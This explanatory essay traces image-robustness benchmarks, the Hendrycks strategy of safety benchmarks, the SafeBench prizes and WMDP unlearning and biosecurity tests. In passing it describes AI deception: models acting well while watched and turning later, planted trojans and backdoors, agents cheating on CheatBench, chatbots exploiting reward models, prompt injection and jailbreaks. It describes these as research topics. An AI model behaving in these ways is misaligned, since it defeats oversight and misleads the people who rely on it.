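Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, asked whether the improvement would carry over to other kinds of damage. Leaving the test corruptions out of training may not be enough to test this, because the changes made to training images can resemble them. For example, overlaying several copies of a photograph, each shifted by a different amount, produces something much like motion blur. In a small experiment, networks trained with such shifts did much better on motion-blurred images without having seen motion blur itself, while training with colour changes gave no benefit.

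To measure resemblance, they recorded how each distortion changes a network's internal representation of an image, averaged over many images. Call this average change f. The distance between a training method and a test corruption is then

d = min over a in A of ‖f(a) − average of f(c)‖

where A is a large sample of the distortions that the method produces and c ranges over examples of the corruption. The formula uses the closest training distortion rather than the average one because a network needs very few relevant examples. When they mixed impulse noise into the training images, error on impulse noise stayed low until the noisy share was almost zero.

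Researchers trained networks with 512 combinations of simple image distortions. The networks generally made fewer errors on a test corruption when their training distortions were closer to it. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between this distance and error was above 0.6.

They then built a new test from 10 corruptions chosen to be unlike those in ImageNet-C, and made it as hard as ImageNet-C for an ordinarily trained network. The table gives the error rates and the share of each method's improvement over ordinary training that remained on the new test.

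| Training method | ImageNet-C error (%) | Error on dissimilar corruptions (%) | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 65% |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 60% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 13% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 55% |

Patch Gaussian adds Gaussian noise to square patches of the training images, which closely resembles one of the corruptions in ImageNet-C. It tied with AugMix on that benchmark but lost nearly all of its advantage over ordinary training on the new test. AugMix kept more than half of its advantage, although that figure depends heavily on which corruptions are included. With two of the ten removed, its error was 54.3%, only about three points lower than with ordinary training. Robust networks that did not rely mainly on distorted training images showed no consistent drop.

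Mintun and colleagues suggest treating each kind of corruption as a single test example. ImageNet-C has millions of images, but by this count its test set has 15 examples. That is far too few to protect against even unintentional overfitting. They recommend holding back a second, dissimilar set of corruptions for the final test. The four extra corruptions supplied with ImageNet-C cannot serve this purpose because they resemble the other 15.

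### Photographs that nobody had damaged

Real images can also be unfamiliar without being noisy or blurred. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, ran 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions to find out whether robustness to artificial damage helps with such changes. Better models tend to do better on everything, so they measured what they call effective robustness:

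ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the model's accuracy on ordinary test images, acc₂ is its accuracy on the unfamiliar ones, and β is the accuracy that standard models with the same acc₁ reach on the unfamiliar images. The straight line that Recht and colleagues found for their new ImageNet photographs predicts that a model with 75% accuracy on the old photographs will score about 63% on the new ones. If that model scored 66% instead, its effective robustness would be about three points. Effective robustness is a better correction than relative mCE, which compares every classifier with AlexNet, however much more accurate the classifier is.

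By this measure, robustness to the kind of damage in ImageNet-C was only weakly related to robustness on the new photographs, with a correlation of 0.24. Most techniques for improving robustness gave no benefit on those photographs. Training on much larger and more varied collections sometimes helped slightly. In the best case, the drop in accuracy shrank from 8.6 points to 7.5.

In *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), which introduced DeepAugment, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues disputed an early version of this conclusion. They built ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys, embroideries and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. ResNet-50 misclassified 7.9% of ordinary photographs from those classes and 63.9% of the renditions. AugMix reduced the error rate on renditions to 58.9%, and AugMix with DeepAugment reduced it to 53.2%. They also collected 1,000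 naturally blurry photographs, and every technique that helped on ImageNet-C helped on these too.

The same paper also contains contrary evidence. A shop-front classifier trained on pictures from North America had an error rate of 27.2% on North American pictures and 56.7% on French ones. None of the four training methods tested brought the French error rate below 55%. The ImageNet-R results also include a real example of the flaw in relative measures. Of all the networks listed, an adversarially trained one had the smallest gap in error between photographs and renditions, but the highest error on both.

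Taori and colleagues later tested ImageNet-R and confirmed that DeepAugment with AugMix had substantial effective robustness on it, 11.2 points. The two groups therefore disagree less about the facts than about how far to generalise from them. A plausible explanation, from Mintun and colleagues, is that training distortions help when they resemble the change being tested. These methods alter texture and fine detail, which distinguish cartoons and blurry photographs from ordinary ones, but they don't alter architecture, which distinguishes French shop fronts from others.

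WILDS, a benchmark made from practical applications, tests changes of that second kind. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, used three of its datasets in a study of more than 3,000 trained models. In the first, a model learns to classify satellite images from 2002 to 2013, is tested on images from 2016 to 2018, and is scored on the region of the world where it does worst. Accuracy on the earlier images predicted accuracy on the later ones, with a straight line explaining 98% of the variation among 162 models after rescaling. In the second, a model identifies animals in pictures from automatic cameras in new places. The line explained 88% of the variation for models that had first trained on ImageNet and 54% for those that had not.

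The third dataset did not fit the pattern. Its task is to decide whether a patch of tissue contains a tumour, and the test patches come from a hospital that contributed no training data. The hospitals stain and photograph their tissue differently. Among models that were 95% accurate on patches from the training hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95%. Results on datasets related to ImageNet-C were also mixed. On CIFAR-10-C, accuracy on images with added fog closely tracked accuracy on uncorrupted images, but accuracy on images with Gaussian noise did not.

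Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that if the training data are noisy and contain details irrelevant to the right answer, a model that is more accurate on familiar data can even be less accurate on unfamiliar data.

A separate robustness leaderboard does little to direct research on the satellite images, because improving ordinary accuracy also improves the robustness score. It is much more useful for the tissue dataset, where a hospital that looked only at ordinary accuracy could not distinguish a safe model from a useless one.

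### LAION-C and the end of unfamiliar fog

ImageNet-C relied on networks having rarely seen heavy noise or digital damage in training, since ImageNet consists mostly of clean photographs. Vision models now learn from enormous collections of web images, many of them blurry, foggy or badly compressed. *The Many Faces of Robustness* described this problem in 2020. A network that first trained on a billion Instagram pictures got 24.2% of ImageNet-R wrong, while the same design without them got 57.5% wrong. But people post a lot of art on Instagram, so the network may simply have seen cartoons like those in ImageNet-R before.

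In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION-400M, one of these web collections, for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions and easily found similar images. They also used a standard measure of how different two sets of images look to a network. The distance from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for their new benchmark, LAION-C.

LAION-C has six distortions that hardly ever occur naturally:

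- Mosaic replaces each tile of the image with another picture of a similar colour.
- Glitched shifts strips of the image sideways and separates the colour channels.
- Vertical lines redraws the image as short, bent line segments.
- Geometric shapes covers it with squares, circles and stars.
- Stickers covers it with small patches of other photographs.
- Luminance checkerboard makes alternate squares much lighter or darker.

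Each distortion comes at five intensities. The benchmark has only 16 broad categories, such as dog, boat and chair, to make a comparison with people practical. Each category has 273 photographs, and the distorted versions total 131,040 images.

Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models and 19 university students. In a darkened room, the students saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons, with a small bonus for high accuracy. They made 11,400 judgements. For each distortion, the table compares the students' accuracy with the best result among the 18 models for which the paper lists full scores.

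| Distortion | Best model (%) | Best person (%) | Average person (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 53.6 | 58.0 | 50.8 |
| Glitched | 78.2 | 78.7 | 71.0 |
| Vertical lines | 58.2 | 55.3 | 43.6 |
| Geometric shapes | 81.0 | 40.4 | 34.3 |
| Stickers | 53.4 | 35.7 | 29.1 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 98.6 | 63.4 | 53.1 |

The best single model scored 67.5% averaged over the six distortions, compared with 55.2% for the best people and 47.0% for the average person. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose models from 2024, scored 54.1% and 50.2%. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet scored 19.9%. A few years earlier, people had been far better than any model at this kind of task.

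The human figures for each distortion come from only about six people, because each student did five blocks of images with one distortion and five with another. The "best person" overall is therefore a combination of several people. On mosaics and glitches, where people and models were close, a larger group might well contain someone clearly better than the best model. Small group size is much less likely to explain the gaps of 18 to 41 points on the last three distortions.

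Models may have won some of these comparisons by methods a person would not use. At the highest intensity, stickers cover about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that some models guess from what remains of the background. They also measured whether people and models make mistakes on the same images:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong, and p_e is the share expected by chance. If a person and a model are each right 60% of the time, they should agree on 52% of images by chance. If they agree on 64%, κ is 12/48, or 0.25. Better scores had not made the models' mistakes more like people's. The measured values of κ were mostly between 0.15 and 0.45, where 1 would mean mistakes on exactly the same images.

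LAION-C separates models far better than older tests do. For nine models trained on the same web collection, the standard deviation of scores was about 27%, compared with an average of about 10% on other common benchmarks of unfamiliar images. Some of this spread is by design, because Li and colleagues set the highest intensities so that either people or a typical current model would do no better than chance. LAION-C also ranks some models' robustness differently. Among 40 models that did reasonably well on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation between the two benchmarks (Kendall's tau) was 0.66, which means that they ordered roughly one pair of models in six differently.

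Images with LAION-C's six distortions can still be classified. When the researchers trained one large model on other ImageNet photographs with the same distortions, its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers. These gains also show how easily a developer could inflate a score, and the researchers ask others not to train on LAION-C except for analysis.

Whether ImageNet-C is obsolete depends on the purpose of the test. A carmaker needs a vision system that works in fog, regardless of whether the system learned about fog from the web or worked it out on the road, so familiar corruptions are still worth testing. A researcher who wants to know how a model handles something new needs images unlike anything in its training data, and these have to become more artificial as training collections grow. LAION-C's mosaics, for example, do not occur on the road.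 LAION-C's value as a safety test therefore rests on the assumption that a model that copes with stickers and glitches will also cope with the next real surprise, and its scores alone cannot confirm that.

More recent benchmarks test models that answer questions about pictures. On *OODBench* (2026), GPT-4o's accuracy was 86.7% on ordinary images, 74.9% on one set of unfamiliar images and 58.9% on a harder set. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) also tests the robustness of such models. The wording of a question can cause failures too, but *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, finds that current benchmarks rarely vary the wording systematically. It calls for tests that change the picture and the wording together. Work on the original problem continues. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) proposes a new way to make networks robust to corruption, and still describes distorting the training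 images as a dominant approach.

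## The 2021–2022 case for building benchmarks to recruit safety researchers

Dan Hendrycks helped build both the 2016 anomaly-detection baseline and ImageNet-C. In 2021 and 2022, he and several colleagues proposed this kind of work as a general strategy. They argued that if someone turns a safety problem into a good benchmark, machine learning researchers will work on it for ordinary professional reasons, whether or not they worry about AI.

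### Why a test might bring in outsiders

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) divided ML safety into four areas. Robustness and monitoring were already established research topics. Alignment means building systems that pursue what people actually value. Systemic safety means using machine learning to reduce dangers around a system, such as software that is easy to hack. The paper called for new benchmarks, including tests of rare events, such as whether a self-driving car ignores a stop sign printed on a shirt.

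They wanted many more people to work on safety, and soon. They cited a study for the US Department of Defense estimating that about 75% of the most critical safety decisions come early in a system's development. The internet's designers gave little thought to security, and decades of patches have not fully made up for it. People also need time to find the faults in new ideas. Alfred Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any map, passed peer review and stood for years before anyone found the flaw. A larger research community could also make safety cheaper for companies, and regulators could ask for more if solutions already existed.

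Benchmarks were the proposed way to recruit these people. Hendrycks wrote the Center for AI Safety's guide to metrics with help from Thomas Woodside, the Center's first employee. It begins, "Metrics drive the ML field." In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) recommend that researchers choose problems by weighing their importance, how few people work on them, and their tractability, meaning how much progress extra work would bring. They add that a problem is more likely to be tractable if it has a benchmark on which researchers are already improving. Building a benchmark can therefore make a problem a better choice for other researchers, even though its importance stays the same.

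Datasets also tend to outlast the methods that researchers test on them. TIMIT, from 1988, and MNIST, from the 1990s, are still familiar, although neural networks have largely replaced the hidden Markov models and support vector machines of that time. Someone worried about AI safety in 2009 was unlikely to invent a technique that still applied after AlexNet, but could have collected a dataset or trained students who later became professors. Datasets can still become outdated, as ImageNet-C did when models began to learn from foggy and blurry pictures on the web.

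The most distinctive part of the argument is its use of microcosms, Hendrycks's term for small problems that resemble large ones. His workshop talk *Surveying Safety Research Directions* (Hendrycks, 2023) uses trojans as an example. One long-term worry is that an AI system could behave well while people are watching and turn on them later. Researchers can't test a future system for this, but they can plant a hidden trigger in a current network and ask others to find it. Some teams then plant triggers that are harder to find, and others build better detectors. A doctoral student can work on trojans without having an opinion about future AI, and companies can use the results now.

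Hendrycks adds that people who cannot find the trojans other people plant have little hope of finding ones that a very capable AI might have. This is a persuasive reason to worry if detectors fail, but their success would be less informative, because a detector that finds every planted trigger might still miss deception that arose in some other way.

Other supporters of safety benchmarks emphasised incentives. Researchers in different countries compete on the same leaderboards, so a safety benchmark could give people in China and the United States a reason to work on the same problem without a political agreement. A well-known safety score could also become part of what makes a model impressive, giving companies a reason to compete on it. With something to measure, regulators and auditors would depend less on their own judgement.

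The same supporters doubted that enough of these tests would appear without outside support. A junior researcher takes a risk by spending a year on a benchmark that nobody may adopt. A company has little reason to publish a test that makes its own products look bad, and governments often lack the technical knowledge to build one. Benchmarks could plausibly help researchers cooperate across borders, since anyone can download a public dataset, but this argument is weakest for governments that regard AI as a military technology, where cooperation would matter most. Those governments are unlikely to change their policies because their academics share a leaderboard with foreign researchers.

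### Rules for building a test that people will use

Most of the design rules in the Center for AI Safety guide are meant to make a new benchmark easier for researchers to adopt. The guide recommends a single overall score because people cannot keep track of a dozen slightly different numbers. Some authors would also rather report one result than eight, and may skip a benchmark that requires all eight.

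The score should have a clear floor and ceiling. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing gives 25% and a perfect system gets 100%, so even someone who has never seen the test can interpret a score of 60%. They could not do the same with cross-entropy loss, a common measure of how well a model's probabilities fit the data, if they were given a value of 1.8. If the ceiling is unclear, researchers may also fear that the best systems have already reached it. The apparent ceiling can be wrong, though, as the attacks on CIFAR-10 showed. The guide also recommends reporting the human score for comparison. It favours tasks on which a machine could eventually beat experts, such as noticing new biological phenomena among many thousands of species.

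Scores should start low, but a low score could also mean that the task is impossible. The builder should therefore publish a trivial method and a modified one that does better, as Hendrycks and Gimpel did on some of their tasks in 2016. Doing this also lets builders discover what is annoying about their own benchmark, such as confusing software or a required package that some companies ban for security reasons. The guide also warns against combining language, vision and game-playing in one benchmark, because few researchers know all three.

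Scoring should be automatic because human graders are expensive and academics need approval from an ethics board to use them. More fundamentally, Hendrycks and Woodside argue that if people have to decide case by case whether a system did well, the benchmark's builder has probably not worked out what doing well means.

A good test varies in many ways at once, which makes it harder to game and more like the real world. A program can produce endless arithmetic problems by changing the numbers in a template, but each random number adds only one kind of variation. Word problems written by many different people also vary in structure, vocabulary and the steps needed to solve them. ImageNet-C is less varied than its size suggests because it uses only 15 kinds of image corruption. Builders may not know in advance which kinds of variation will matter. According to the guide, ImageNet's large number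 of categories made it harder to game, but nobody realised this until about a decade later.

Finally, the builder should avoid frequent updates, because scores from different years are comparable only if the test has stayed the same. However, a fixed test also gives people years to find shortcuts. Part of the guide's solution is for reviewers to reject methods that exploit a quirk of the benchmark. Because reviewers sometimes miss these methods, the builder should also keep producing good research on the problem as an example to others.

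### How many items does a 1% gain need?

The guide's rule that a few thousand items can reveal a 1% improvement holds only for some ways of comparing systems.

Suppose two models each score about 80%, and each takes its own separate test of 5,000 items. The typical chance error in one score is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 5,000) ≈ 0.57 percentage points

The difference between two independent scores has a typical error √2 times that of a single score, or 0.80 points. By the usual 95% standard, the models must differ by about 1.6 points (1.96 × 0.80) before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. A true one-point improvement would reach this threshold only about a quarter of the time.

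If both models answer the same 5,000 items, the comparison is much more sensitive. Items that both get right, or both get wrong, cannot affect the difference between their scores. Suppose that on 4% of the items, or 200, one model is right and the other is wrong. The threshold is then

1.96 × √(0.04 / 5,000) ≈ 0.55 percentage points

If the models were equally good, we would expect each to win about 100 of the 200 disputed items. A result of 114 to 86 is just lopsided enough to count as evidence that one is better. A true improvement of one point would now pass the test about 94% of the time. Reaching 80% would take about 3,100 shared items, or about 25,000 items for each model with separate tests.

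So the guide's rule works well for comparing an existing method with a slightly modified version on the same questions, but less well for comparing systems that make quite different mistakes. If two models disagreed on 20% of 5,000 shared items, the threshold would be about 1.2 points. These calculations leave out differences between training runs of the same method.

### Paying people to build benchmarks

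The Center for AI Safety first tried to attract benchmark builders with a contest that had an August 2023 deadline. It offered $50,000 to $100,000 for each winning idea, up to $500,000 in total. Entrants needed to submit only a short written proposal, not a dataset. The Future Fund, a charitable fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was to provide the money. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and the organisers called off the contest, apparently because they had lost the funding.

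Another contest from that period offered $625,000 for better results on Autocast, a 2022 benchmark of forecasting questions, such as whether North Korea would launch a long-range missile by a given date. This was closer to DARPA's speech contests, which gave money to people for doing well on a test rather than for building one.

The Center tried again in March 2024 with SafeBench, a competition funded by the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences. It attracted nearly 100 entries and awarded $250,000 to eight of them in April 2025, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*. Judges considered how clearly each benchmark assessed safety, whether progress on it would be beneficial, and how easy it was to evaluate systems with it. *Challenges or prizes related to top problems*, an online list of contests, adds that entries should be fine-grained and suitably difficult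 and should include working code. These criteria closely follow the guide's design rules.

| Winner | Prize | What it tests | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | $50,000 | Solving professional-level hacking exercises | 40 tasks |
| AgentDojo | $50,000 | Whether AI agents obey malicious instructions hidden in the data they read | 97 tasks, over 600 security cases |
| BackdoorLLM | $50,000 | Ways of planting hidden triggers in language models | Many attacks and models |
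| CVE-Bench | $20,000 | Exploiting known critical flaws in web applications | 40 flaws |
| JailBreakV | $20,000 | Whether text jailbreaks also work on models that accept images | 20,000 text prompts, 8,000 images |
| Poser | $20,000 | Using a model's internals to tell if it is only pretending to be well behaved | 324 pairs of models |
| Situational Awareness Dataset | $20,000 | What a model knows about itself and its circumstances | Over 13,000 questions |
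| BioLP-bench | $20,000 | Finding mistakes in biology laboratory instructions | Not stated |

Cybench has had the clearest later use. By the time the Center announced the prizes, the US and UK governments' AI safety institutes and the AI company Anthropic had used it to test leading models. But it breaks the rule about size, because it has only 40 tasks, each worth 2.5 points. If two models differed on eight tasks and one model solved seven of those, its lead could still be luck. It would have to solve all eight, a lead of 20 points, to meet the usual standard for statistical significance.

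This matters less than it would for a benchmark meant to guide research, because the institutes mainly want to know what a model can do. Cybench, CVE-Bench and BioLP-bench also measure skills that could help an attacker. They are useful safety tests, but they do not fit the original plan of attracting people to a problem and rewarding them for progress on it. AgentDojo and Poser fit that plan much better, because a higher score means a better defence or detector.

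The Center for AI Safety still describes benchmarks as central to its work. Its *AI Safety Research* page says that it seeks to develop "foundational benchmarks and methods" and does not pursue research that makes systems safer only by making them more capable in general. CheatBench, which it released in September 2026, gives AI agents difficult assignments with opportunities to cheat, such as hidden answers or another agent's work to copy, and records how often they try. The page also lists several tests of general ability, including Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, so the Center's work now extends well beyond the 2021 programme.

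### Objections and replies

Some safety properties may be hard to score automatically. Whether a chatbot has manipulated somebody, for example, depends on the person and the situation, and two careful judges may disagree. Yu and colleagues recommend that benchmark builders identify what they can and cannot measure. Hendrycks and Woodside's rule against human graders could make this problem worse by steering researchers toward whatever is easiest to score.

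Supporters reply that researchers can sometimes design an experiment that doesn't need human judges. In his 2023 talk, Hendrycks gives an example involving reward models, which are networks that predict which answers people would prefer. Developers train chatbots to get high scores from these models, and a chatbot may learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes. To study this cheaply, researchers take one good reward model as the standard and use its outputs to train a weaker one. They then train a chatbot to get high scores from the weaker model and rate its answers with both. If the weaker model's score keeps rising while the better model's score falls, the chatbot is exploiting the weaker model's mistakes. Researchers can then compare remedies automatically, but the better model is an imperfect substitute for people, so a remedy that improves its scores may not produce answers that people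 prefer.

Another worry is that safety benchmarks could speed up AI progress in general. A researcher can improve an anomaly-detection score by training the same network on ten times as much data, then publish the result as safety research. But the extra data also makes the network better at nearly everything else, including things that might be dangerous. To address this, Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend reporting a general measure, such as ImageNet accuracy, beside every safety score, and preferring methods that raise the safety score with little change to the general one. They found that more accurate ImageNet models tend to be better at detecting anomalies, but that some methods improve detection without a matching gain in accuracy.

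Some researchers argue that they need more capable systems to study long-term dangers. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that many neglected safety problems do not require such systems, and that safety researchers can wait for the rest of the field to build them. Their advice is sensible but hard to enforce. A benchmark's builder can ask people to report both safety and general capability scores but cannot stop them from using the benchmark to improve a product. SafeBench at least required entrants to separate safety clearly from general capability.

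They also take up the objection that safety research could create false confidence and lead companies to release systems sooner. In 2022 they thought the more pressing problem was that many companies had no serious safety work at all, though they advised the field to be on guard. A good benchmark score can certainly encourage too much confidence. Hendrycks and Mazeika measure reliability in "nines":

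k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

where p is the chance of success. A system that succeeds 90% of the time has one nine, and one that succeeds 99.99% of the time has four. But a system could make no mistakes on a 5,000-item test and still, at 95% confidence, have a failure rate as high as about 6 in 10,000. That is little more than three nines. A test large enough to compare two research methods may be far too small to show that either is safe to use.

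The remaining objection is that theory may have to come first. If researchers do not yet understand what it would mean for an AI system to have a goal or to deceive someone, an early benchmark could lead thousands of people to work on the wrong thing. Hendrycks replies in his talk that he wants many partial solutions that together reduce risk, and that safety is not a mathematics problem for someone like Henri Poincaré to solve. ImageNet's history gives this reply some support, since its rankings held up despite the theoretical warnings about reusing test sets.

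Honesty shows why building a benchmark still requires some conceptual work. Hendrycks separates truthfulness into accuracy, calibration (confidence that matches how often the model is right) and honesty (asserting what the model believes). A test that only checks whether statements are true rewards greater knowledge, even in a model that would lie under pressure. When the Center introduced its honesty benchmark MASK in 2025, it said that many earlier honesty tests had measured accuracy. Builders needed to distinguish the two before collecting data, though they could do so without a complete theory of deception.

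Hendrycks and colleagues had themselves warned in 2021 against concentrating too heavily on any one simplified problem, such as small, deliberate changes to images.

### Did researchers change direction?

Other researchers took up the 2016 baseline and ImageNet-C before anyone wrote the strategy down, and this is the best evidence that it worked. But Hendrycks co-wrote several of the best-known early responses to these tests, including Outlier Exposure, AugMix and DeepAugment. Those papers show that he followed his own advice about maintaining a research area, but they don't show that he recruited anyone else.

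Researchers' attention did not always bring much progress. For example, gains on ImageNet's harder anomalies were small. Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote in 2022 that early work had made anomaly detection more mature than it would otherwise have been, but they did not estimate what would have happened without that work. They hoped anomaly detection might become simple and reliable enough to include in regulation after a crisis.

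The 2021 paper had some influence on how people describe the field. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) presents the 2021 paper's four areas and notes that they cover more than a 2016 list of safety problems, which was mostly about robustness and alignment. But adopting someone's categories is much easier than changing one's research, so this is weak evidence that the paper changed what researchers work on. Citation counts are also weak evidence, since a paper can cite a safety benchmark in its introduction and never use it.

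There are more safety benchmarks now. Researchers released at least 144 open datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models between June 2018 and December 2024. This number doesn't measure how many people worked on them, and a dataset recruits researchers only if others use it.

The number of SafeBench entries also does not show how many entrants were new to safety. Cybench is the kind of result the organisers must have hoped for. Stanford Law School's *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize* reports that a law student and a team of computer science students built it with help from established professors in both fields. But the rules accepted any benchmark released after the competition opened, so some teams may have entered work they would have done anyway.

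Some evidence suggests that many safety researchers entered the field through something other than benchmarks. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a community that built a "parallel universe" in which young researchers can get training and funding and publish their own work without joining mainstream machine learning. If that is accurate, the field has grown partly by staying apart from the people benchmarks were supposed to attract. According to its *Field Building* page, the Center for AI Safety also offers researchers free use of its computers, so even those who came to safety through the Center may have come for something other than a benchmark.

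The main difficulty in judging whether benchmarks recruit safety researchers is the lack of a comparison case. Research on adversarial examples had already produced thousands of papers when RobustBench was still new, so the leaderboard cannot explain most of that interest. Work on the safety of language models grew after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and it would probably have grown without any new benchmarks. To separate these causes, someone could compare safety topics that gained a benchmark in a given year with similar topics that did not, and count the authors in each group who had never published on safety before. Authors' earlier work matters because researchers who move from one safety problem to another do not enlarge the field.

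A funder could get a clearer answer by choosing at random which of several equally good benchmark proposals to fund, then counting the outside researchers working on each problem a few years later. SafeBench had only eight winners, too few for this test, and its judges chose the entries they thought best. If the winning topics had later attracted more researchers than the losing ones, the reason might have been that the judges picked topics that were already about to become popular.

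## Hazardous knowledge since 2024: benchmarks on which a high score is a warning

On most of the benchmarks described so far, researchers who want a safer system try to raise the score. Rewarding high scores on tests of dangerous knowledge would encourage the wrong work. In March 2024, the Center for AI Safety and a large group of collaborators published the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a test on which researchers compete to lower the score (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024, *The WMDP Benchmark*).

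### Questions that stop short of the dangerous part

The first version of WMDP has 4,157 four-option multiple-choice questions: 1,520 on biology, 2,225 on computer security and 412 on chemistry. It cost more than $200,000 to develop. Academics and consultants worked out how somebody might use a language model to prepare a biological, chemical or computer attack, then wrote questions about what that person would need to know. About two-thirds of the computer security questions concern finding weaknesses in software and preparing to exploit them, which Li and colleagues describe as often the hardest stage of an attack.

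A public benchmark on building weapons would help attackers, so the question writers asked about knowledge that precedes the dangerous knowledge, is closely related to it or forms one part of it. For example, developing new viruses builds on research into making existing pathogens more transmissible, so a model that knows nothing about that research is unlikely to be much help. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. Two more looked for sensitive information in each biology and chemistry question, and lawyers checked the whole set against US export rules.

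The experts removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Li and colleagues kept these private and used them to test whether the public questions were a good proxy for the sensitive ones. Two models each scored about the same on both sets before the researchers tried to remove the models' dangerous knowledge, and again afterwards. Two models are too few to establish that the proxy is good. WMDP scores also rise with a model's general ability.

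### Removing what a model knows

Companies prevent misuse mainly by training models to refuse harmful requests, but jailbreaks can get around refusals. A jailbreak is much less useful to an attacker if the model lacks the hazardous knowledge. Unlearning removes such knowledge from a trained model. Li and colleagues thought that work on hazardous knowledge was stuck for lack of a public benchmark, so they designed WMDP both to measure hazardous knowledge and to give unlearning research a target.

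A good unlearning method lowers a model's WMDP score to about 25%, the result of guessing, and leaves its other abilities intact. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and MT-Bench, a test of conversation, measure those abilities. The method may use scientific papers and computer code on the dangerous topics but not the WMDP questions, because the model could then pass by forgetting only the answers to those 4,157 questions.

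The paper's own method, CUT, changes the model's internal activity when it reads about a dangerous topic. It first computes a direction that leads from expert to novice:

h = M₀("You are a novice at penetration testing") − M₀("You are an expert at penetration testing")

M₀ is the original model's activity in one layer, and penetration testing means attacking a computer system to find its weaknesses. Training then minimises, on average,

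‖M(x_f) − (M₀(x_f) + c·h)‖² + α · ‖M(x_r) − M₀(x_r)‖²

where M is the altered model's activity, x_f is a hazardous text and x_r an ordinary one from Wikipedia. The first term pushes the model toward a novice's reaction to hazardous texts, by an amount that c controls. The second keeps its reaction to ordinary texts unchanged, and α sets how much that matters.

The table gives the results for two open models, along with those of SCRUB, an earlier method. The figures other than MT-Bench are percentages.

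| Test | Zephyr-7B | Zephyr-7B after SCRUB | Zephyr-7B after CUT | Yi-34B | Yi-34B after CUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 65.5 | 45.2 | 29.3 | 76.3 | 30.9 |
| WMDP cyber | 42.9 | 38.4 | 24.9 | 45.8 | 29.2 |
| MMLU | 58.5 | 53.7 | 57.0 | 72.9 | 69.0 |
| MT-Bench | 7.33 | 7.09 | 7.20 | 7.65 | 7.11 |

CUT eliminated nearly 90% of each model's advantage over guessing in biology, and lowered Zephyr's MMLU score by 1.5 points and Yi's by almost four. Those averages understate the loss in some subjects. Scores on college biology and computer science stayed about the same, but scores on introductory virology and computer security fell a lot. A medical student or someone who defends a company's network would want that knowledge. Li and colleagues suggest that companies could give approved users the original model. They did not try to remove chemistry knowledge, because they were unsure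 that the benefit would justify the loss.

"The WMDP Benchmark" also tested whether the altered models still held knowledge that they did not show. Simple classifiers trained to read the right answer from the models' internal activity did only slightly better than chance. An automated jailbreak got the original Yi-34B to answer in under 50 steps but got only gibberish from the altered version after 2,500, though this test used just one biology question and one cybersecurity question. The removal may not last, because CUT does not prevent someone who has downloaded the altered model from teaching it the same material again.

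WMDP has kept researchers working on the problem. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) uses it to compare a new method with an established one, RMU, and reports that the new method leads to lower scores on hazardous questions and slightly higher scores on MMLU. One of its two test models is again Zephyr-7B. With 7 billion parameters, Zephyr is small enough that a doctoral student can afford to experiment on it, but it was never the model people feared. Some open models of late 2026 have hundreds of billions of parameters.

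### Troubleshooting in virology

Li and colleagues warn that a model with a high WMDP score may still be unable to combine its knowledge into the sequence of steps a weapon requires. Later tests are closer to practical work. The Virology Capabilities Test covers laboratory methods and experiments that have gone wrong, but excludes explicitly hazardous material. Each question has four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it picks every correct statement and no incorrect one, so guessing scores almost nothing.

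Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) evaluates the company's open model Beam and twelve other open models on the 107 text-only questions in the test's July 2026 version. Another 172 questions need images. Expert virologists scored 21.1% on the text-only part, Beam scored 52%, and GLM-5.2, the best of the thirteen models, scored 56.4%.

The scoring rule makes this gap look larger than it may be. Suppose every question has seven statements and mistakes are independent. Someone who judges 80% of statements correctly would get the whole question right 0.8⁷ of the time, or 21%, which is the experts' score. Reaching Beam's 52% would require judging about 91% of statements correctly. The models still do clearly better, but by a smaller margin. With only 107 questions, chance alone moves a score near 50% by about five points, so the order of the leading models means little.

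Reflection AI also reports results on three other tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. One covers human pathogens that specialists selected for their potential use as weapons.

| Test | Text questions | Expert reference (%) | Beam (%) | Best of 13 open models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 107 | 21.1 | 52.0 | 56.4 |
| Human pathogens | 100 | 31 | 61.0 | 61.0 |
| Molecular biology | 200 | 33 | 48.5 | 59.3 |
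| Advanced biology research | 96 | 14 | 37.9 | 47.9 |

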